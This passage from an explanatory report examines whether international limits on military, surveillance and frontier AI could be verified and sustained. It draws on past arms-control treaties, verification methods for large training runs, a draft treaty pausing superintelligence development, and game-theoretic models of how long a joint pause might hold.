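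*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic, calling it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. It ranks AI as the worst case on all eight of its criteria, including low barriers to entry. Those barriers are low for facial recognition but not for frontier models, which companies train on many thousands of expensive chips.

### How a software update changes a camera or a drone

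A software update can convert a civilian AI system to military use, while arming a merchant ship takes weeks in a shipyard, where spies might notice it.

Suppose a city installs cameras that send video to a server, where a program counts cars. The city then installs another program that finds faces in the same video and compares them with the faces of people the police want to find. If the cameras are sharp enough, they don't need to be changed. The police can also run the new program on stored video to trace people who walked past before it was installed.

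Similarly, if a drone's software can steer it towards a target chosen by the pilot and can also recognise tanks, a programmer can make the software select the most tank-like object in view instead of waiting for the pilot to choose. This may take only a small change to the code, though making the selection reliable takes far more work.

An inspector who approves a drone in the morning can't know what software it will run that evening. A government could also remove a banned feature before an inspection and put it back afterwards. The inspecting country would therefore learn very little from occasional visits, but continuous access to the software would reveal far more than the inspected country would be comfortable sharing.

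### Frontier training, autonomous weapons and surveillance

Frontier training is probably the easiest of the three to limit. Its data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and show up on satellite images, though outsiders can't see what the chips are computing. A treaty could partly avoid this problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles to make limits on military ones easier to check. That ban might have cost the economy too much, and a cap on training would hold back medical and scientific models. Inspectors could also learn about a company's methods, its customers and any military work in the same building.

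A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. Drones are small, many companies can make them, and the feature a treaty would ban is in the software. Inspecting that software would also reveal how a drone recognises targets and copes with jamming, which an enemy could use to hide its tanks.

With surveillance AI, foreigners can see the cameras on any street but not the programs on the police servers. Those servers may also hold files on dissidents and informants, so a government that fears its own people would be as reluctant to open them as Saddam Hussein was to open his security office. The bigger obstacle is that police cameras rarely threaten other countries, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model, one state makes concessions because another state's weapons threaten it.

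### What happened to four earlier treaties

| Treaty | What it limits | Members | How members check | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer | 109 | No system | Largely |
| Landmines, 1997 | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | 162 | States' own reports; campaigners' research | Until some members felt threatened |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use | 193 | International inspectors | Mostly, with serious cheating |
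| START, 1991 | Long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and their warheads | United States and Soviet Union, later four of its successor states including Russia | Satellites, shared data and inspections | Yes, until it expired in 2009 |

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. According to FAS, an American scientists' group, it does not forbid states from developing or stockpiling them, and it has no inspections or penalties. The United Nations lists 109 parties. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that the United States made the ban possible by reversing a 22-year-old policy. There is little sign that armies have used such weapons since. Armies gave up very little under the ban, because they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and could keep their lasers for measuring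 distances and guiding bombs.

The landmine treaty required more of its members, who have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. It has no permanent inspectors, so campaigners do much of the checking and publish an annual report. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during its war with Russia, although the treaty does not allow this. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine now drops mines from drones and that Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* notes that Russia, the United States, China and India never joined.

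The five countries that withdrew from the treaty did so openly, because they were afraid of Russia, a neighbour that had never accepted the ban. Better monitoring would not have kept them in. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could lose the same members for the same reason.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out 2,053 inspections while members destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, according to NACWC, India's authority for the convention. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* puts the membership at 193 states.

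Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but did not declare everything. It had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The full extent of the cheating began to emerge only after Bashar al-Assad's regime fell. In May 2026 inspectors found a large undeclared stock with the help of the new government, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

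Detection doesn't always lead to punishment either. The *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office) accuses Russia of poisoning people with the nerve agent Novichok and using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention and remains a member. Any member can demand an inspection at short notice almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often avoids acting on violations to protect the agreement. This is a problem for Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that a state will respond when it catches the other cheating.

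START fits the theory best. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and inspectors could count the warheads on a missile under a cover that hid the warheads' design. Both sides had met the limits by the end of 2001.

A successor, New START, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads in 2010. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that the two countries extended it for five years in 2021. But Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

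Monitoring therefore seems to better explain which agreements rivals can sign than which ones last. The ban on blinding lasers has held without checks because few armies wanted the weapon, while New START broke down despite good inspections once relations collapsed. Armies want AI far more than they wanted these lasers, so an AI treaty would probably need both good monitoring and reasonable relations between rivals.

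### Why limits on AI might still be possible

Optimists point out that frontier AI depends on scarce equipment as well as software. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. The UN's scientific panel found that most of the computing power is in the United States and China. Like uranium enrichment, frontier training needs rare equipment and large facilities.

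Gan adds that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few players and a large shared stake, and a pause by two leading AI powers would have both. But Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes, so it probably makes an agreement look easier than it is. The scarcity of chips also helps very little in limiting cameras and drones.

Shared fear could make governments accept more intrusive checks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that this happened with nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and later in the 1960s governments agreed to inspections that they might otherwise have seen as intruding on their sovereignty. In the numerical example above, if the danger of a race raises S from 10 to 20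 and nothing else changes, the minimum level of monitoring falls from 50% to about 19%. B can tolerate 40% at the site with many secrets, so a deal becomes possible there too.

Finke assumes that governments negotiating limits would fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war. The evidence for this is a 2023 statement signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, which does not show what either government believes. Neither Trump nor Xi has offered to slow AI development, though events or new leaders could change this. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic political upheaval can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

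Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, as in the laser protocol, states limit what they do with AI instead of what they possess. States could agree not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, or not to use autonomous weapons against people. They would not have to inspect each other's software, but they would discover most violations only after the harm was done.

Violations of a treaty on autonomous weapons might go undetected even after the weapons are used. A soldier's eye injuries can show that the enemy used a blinding laser, but a burnt-out truck does not show whether a pilot or a program chose it as a target. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours agreements but accepts that they may bring little security without credible verification. Limits on use also leave laboratories free to develop the technology, so such limits would redirect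 research only if armies stopped paying for weapons they had promised not to use.

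## Could limits on AI be verified, and how long would they hold?

Governments could probably verify a limit on the largest AI training runs, though engineers have yet to build and test much of the equipment this would require. The same methods would reveal almost nothing about police cameras or drones, because these can use small models and ordinary hardware.

### What outsiders can observe

The chips for frontier training come from a handful of factories. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips at these factories and use sales and shipping records to trace them to data centres. The operators of those data centres keep invoices, building plans and records of what the computers ran. Many people also know about frontier training. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google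 DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini.

Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a centre with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with the power of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100.

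Finding a data centre does not tell inspectors what its chips are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four checks. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of training runs, and a company declares a run below the limit. Inspectors would have to establish that:

1. the company did the run it declared;
2. the run kept to the rules;
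3. the company's known data centres did no other large runs;
4. nobody has a hidden data centre.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle cover all four checks, though some need extra tools to do so.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Main drawback |
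|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, data and code a chip used | Limited versions exist | Hackers can probably defeat current versions |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware | The taps could spy on or sabotage the data centre |
| Sensors for power and heat, with reruns of some work | Large amounts of undeclared computing | Technical problems remain | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
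| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | Could start soon | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that do not match | Could start soon | Staff may lie, or reveal other secrets |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chip features would give the most detail. Secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software is approved, and that software could sign a record of every job the chip does. Confidential computing would let inspectors test a model without seeing its contents, which Britain's AI Security Institute has tried in a pilot with Anthropic. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features, and manufacturers often cannot repair faulty hardware after selling it. Replacing four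 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Sensors avoid much of this problem because engineers can attach them to existing chips. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared training on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the results nearly matched. They would also compare the electricity the chips used with what the declared work should need, and the company would have to explain any large difference. Putting a sensor on every chip would give the greatest precision but require millions of devices. One sensor per rack of computers would be cheaper but would miss more.

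Both sides could guard a trusted computer together, and the inspected country could let only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leave the building. This would ease the conflict between monitoring and secrecy that has blocked other arms control agreements, but both sides would first have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but they may fail together. A government that can frighten employees out of reporting a secret project can also coach them for interviews. AI could weaken these methods further by reducing the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues call the six methods largely independent, which seems truer of the three technical methods than of the three that rely on people.

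Some designs would also let inspectors shut AI down. A chip could be made to stop working unless it regularly received permission, which would stop a hidden data centre even if nobody found it. But whoever controlled the permissions could also disable another country's hospitals or banks. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

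Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would halt it for as long as it takes to make the technology safe, possibly decades. All states could join, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. Both would have to agree before the council could act, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the treaty day to day. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for nuclear material.

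The main limits depend on how many arithmetical operations a training run uses.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
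| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared sites open to inspection |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The treaty would therefore leave small groups of chips alone without making it easy to use them for a banned run. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban another run of that size.

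Members would have 120 days to find and register their larger groups of chips. After that, owners could keep running existing models under inspection. Inspectors could require slow connections between chips, because chips usually exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one.

A university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would have to show its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors. They would visit the site to check that the university used only methods on an approved list, and either country could refuse permission. The technical body could make approval easier for medical research and self-driving cars.

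Countries outside the treaty would find it hard to buy AI chips. Members could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting the prohibited work. Keeping chips in a few known places would make them easier to disable.

### Would it work, and who would control it?

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They suggest starting with transparency and adding limits as political support grows. They also recognise that a government in charge of searching its own territory could hide a project there. A country that abandoned the treaty could also restart quickly with its declared chips. Destroying the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but the world would lose many safe uses of AI.

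The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it poorly predicts what a model can do, because better data and methods can make a small model more capable than an older, larger one. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it.

Others object to the power that such controls create. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed attempts to stop AI from spreading, partly because these would concentrate control in a few hands. Under the draft treaty, a Chinese or American official could block a European university's project even if that university's government had no vote on the council. Governments would also monitor AI researchers, which would be especially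 dangerous where courts do not protect them.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. For people who doubt either condition, the treaty's concentration of power is the more certain danger. Limiting inspectors' authority would help, but two governments would still make the main decisions.

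### Why ideas are harder to monitor than chips

A limit on computing would weaken over time if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which sixteen H100 chips could perform in about nine days.

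The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into faster AI chips, better general-purpose training methods, and ways to spread training across many sites. Research on particular applications, such as finding new drugs, could continue.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains why such restrictions would be hard to check. About half the technical improvements behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Researchers can also share an idea in a conversation or a short file. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, but the encryption program PGP spread worldwide within a few years of its release in 1991.

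Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. If this research became a crime, Scher expects total effort to fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

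Scher lists 28 possible measures. Some, such as interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, resemble the methods for checking data centres. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Other measures would put inspectors inside research organisations, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978, or have an AI system look for banned work in a company's code. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

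Verifying limits on AI would require a lot of surveillance. Employers might have to install monitoring software on researchers' computers, and intelligence agencies might follow people with the relevant skills. A government could use the same powers against a researcher it disliked for other reasons.

Scher thinks AI could be doing a substantial share of AI research, or even all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. Monitoring an AI system raises fewer privacy concerns than monitoring a person, but anyone who obtains a copy can run it secretly. The 2025 draft was based on the assumption that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If that is no longer true, they would also have to check how people use finished models, which is harder and more intrusive.

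### How long a pause might last

In a joint pause, both countries would stop improving their models but continue safety research. In Gan's model, a laggard that secretly resumed work as soon as the pause began would catch up in 12 months, the same as if the leader had paused alone. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a laggard that resumed later would catch up faster, in 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

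The arithmetic is simpler for two equal countries. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. Suppose a cheat would gain a decisive advantage by making as much progress as it could have made in the first 12 months without a pause. If it starts d months into the pause, it needs

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

This gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years. The figure falls because the cheat has the same research to do each time but more computing power.

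Gan examines whether countries would keep to a pause by comparing what each would gain from different outcomes. In the main example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and cheating that draws no response is worth 3.2. A country caught cheating in time ends up in a race, so if the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. That equals the value of a joint pause when q is 32%. Above that level, cheating is worth less than pausing, so inspections can deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it.

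A joint pause needs more intensive monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average rate at which inspectors would discover a secret project. The chance of discovery over w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, while a joint pause raises it by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will accept m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery. After 18.9 months, the laggard's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring required would reduce each country's payoff by more than the pause adds.

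Different assumptions change the result a great deal.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Responding to a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The laggard matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
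| The laggard has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Gan finds three conditions for a voluntary agreement to pause AI research. Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive, monitoring has to cost each country less than the country gains from the pause, and each country has to be willing to restart its own research if it catches the other cheating. Even then, the countries might race, because racing is also a stable outcome in the model.

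The third condition can fail if AI is extremely dangerous. If a race would probably end in disaster, a country that catches its rival cheating may stay paused rather than make the danger worse. The rival then has little reason to fear being caught. When Gan uses the scenario's 80% risk of disaster from a race, the pause is stable only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race somewhat less deadly. When the danger is much lower, the countries gain too little from a pause to justify much monitoring.

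The month in which cooperation ends depends on values Gan chose for illustration, so it is not a forecast for the United States and China. The standard for deterrence is also low, since a 32% chance of detection leaves a 68% chance that an attempt succeeds. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for in the example.

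The general warning about growing compute is more useful. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, and Scher and colleagues think one might have to last for decades. Over that time, a treaty that limited training but let countries stockpile chips would become steadily easier to break. The draft treaty could slow the growth in compute by limiting chip production and banning research into better chips.

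### When should the limits end?

Countries may refuse to join an agreement if they cannot see how it would end. Finke compares seven conditions for loosening a limit on computing. In this table, accuracy means how well each condition shows that AI has become safe enough.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
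| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members choose the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the limits, but experts disagree on how much progress would be enough. The rating for incidents seems too high, because someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and a period without incidents involving older models is little evidence that the next ones will be safe.

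Earlier treaties offer little guidance because they mostly specify how a member can leave, not how members will know that the treaty has achieved its purpose. START had a term of 15 years and allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. In 2002, the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences because it wanted to build more of them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognise the withdrawal.

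Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to finish a frontier data centre. This is meant to give members time to respond if a country outside the treaty starts catching up.

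If the limits had a fixed five-year term, companies could spend the fifth year preparing to race. A government that wanted the limits to end could also reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Still, a five-year term may be easier to accept than a pause with no end date, and it would give members time to improve their monitoring.

### Small models and ordinary hardware

Nearly all these methods are for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. They accept that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The same is true of surveillance. A standard facial recognition network needs roughly 70 billion operations to learn from one image, so training it on six million images, 20 times each, takes about 10¹⁹ operations. That is a thousandth of the level at which the draft treaty would begin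 monitoring, and 16 H100s could in theory finish the training in about ten minutes.

Using the network takes even less equipment. The new Chinese police cameras can analyse video on their own chips, and the Russian V2U drone reportedly carries a small Nvidia computer, so satellite images of data centres would not reveal either system.

A treaty on frontier AI would have some effect on future language models that armies use for planning or censors use to read messages. But armies and censors could keep using existing open-weight models, which are already good enough for much of this work. The draft treaty would also let researchers keep working on particular applications, and some who could no longer improve general-purpose models might move into facial recognition or drone guidance. A successful treaty could therefore push research in a direction that Acemoglu would dislike.

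### Checking autonomous weapons

Verification of autonomous weapons would have to focus on how armies use them. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep secure records showing that a person controlled each attack. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, what order the operator gave and when.
2. The army keeps the record secret but sends an international body a hash, a short code calculated from the record. Changing the record would change the code.
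3. If another country complains about an attack, the body asks to see the record and recalculates the code. A different result shows that somebody has altered the record.

This would protect military secrets better than giving inspectors all the software. But an army could claim it had lost the record, or fail to report an attack at all. Even a genuine record might show only that an officer pressed a button after a few seconds, as some Israeli officers said they did with Lavender's targets. The rules would need to specify how much the operator must know and how long a check should take.

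Governments could also run tests in front of foreign observers to show that their weapons wait for an order or stay within a set area. Such a test applies only to the software installed that day. Inspectors could check hardware more easily, for example whether a drone's computer is powerful enough to recognise targets, but many human-controlled drones also have computers that powerful.

After an attack, investigators may be able to examine a captured drone and find out what its software can do. They would still need other evidence to establish what the drone did, as the case of the Kargu-2 in Libya showed. Investigations would work best if states had already agreed to keep records and hand them over.

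### Checking surveillance

The EU has already passed a law requiring facial recognition systems to keep records. From December 2027, systems that identify people at a distance will have to record when police used them, which database they searched, which images produced a match and who checked the result. An independent regulator could compare these records with the permissions judges gave, but in a country without independent courts or regulators, the police would be checking their own use of the systems.

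Technical tests are already common. NIST compares facial recognition software from companies around the world, including Chinese ones, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London police's system in 2023. These tests measure errors, which can lead police to stop the wrong person. They do not show whom the police are looking for, and a more accurate system is also better at finding protesters.

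Investigators have exposed abuses of spyware because it can leave traces on a victim's phone. Cameras leave no such evidence with the people they identify, so outsiders depend on leaked documents, procurement records or copies of the software, such as the police app from Xinjiang that Human Rights Watch examined. Protecting whistleblowers and publishing contracts would help in democracies, but the governments that people most want to investigate are the least likely to do either.

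Suppliers could do some of the checking. A company that maintains a system often knows which functions its customer has switched on, and could require usage records before providing updates. This would give governments that export surveillance technology a way to enforce human rights conditions after a sale. It would not work for software that a police force develops itself or can run without the supplier.

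International inspections of police systems are possible in principle. Under a protocol to the UN convention against torture, experts can visit prisons and police stations to see how a government treats people in its custody. A similar agreement could let inspectors examine watchlists and records of searches. But states would have to consent, and neither China nor the United States has joined the protocol on torture.
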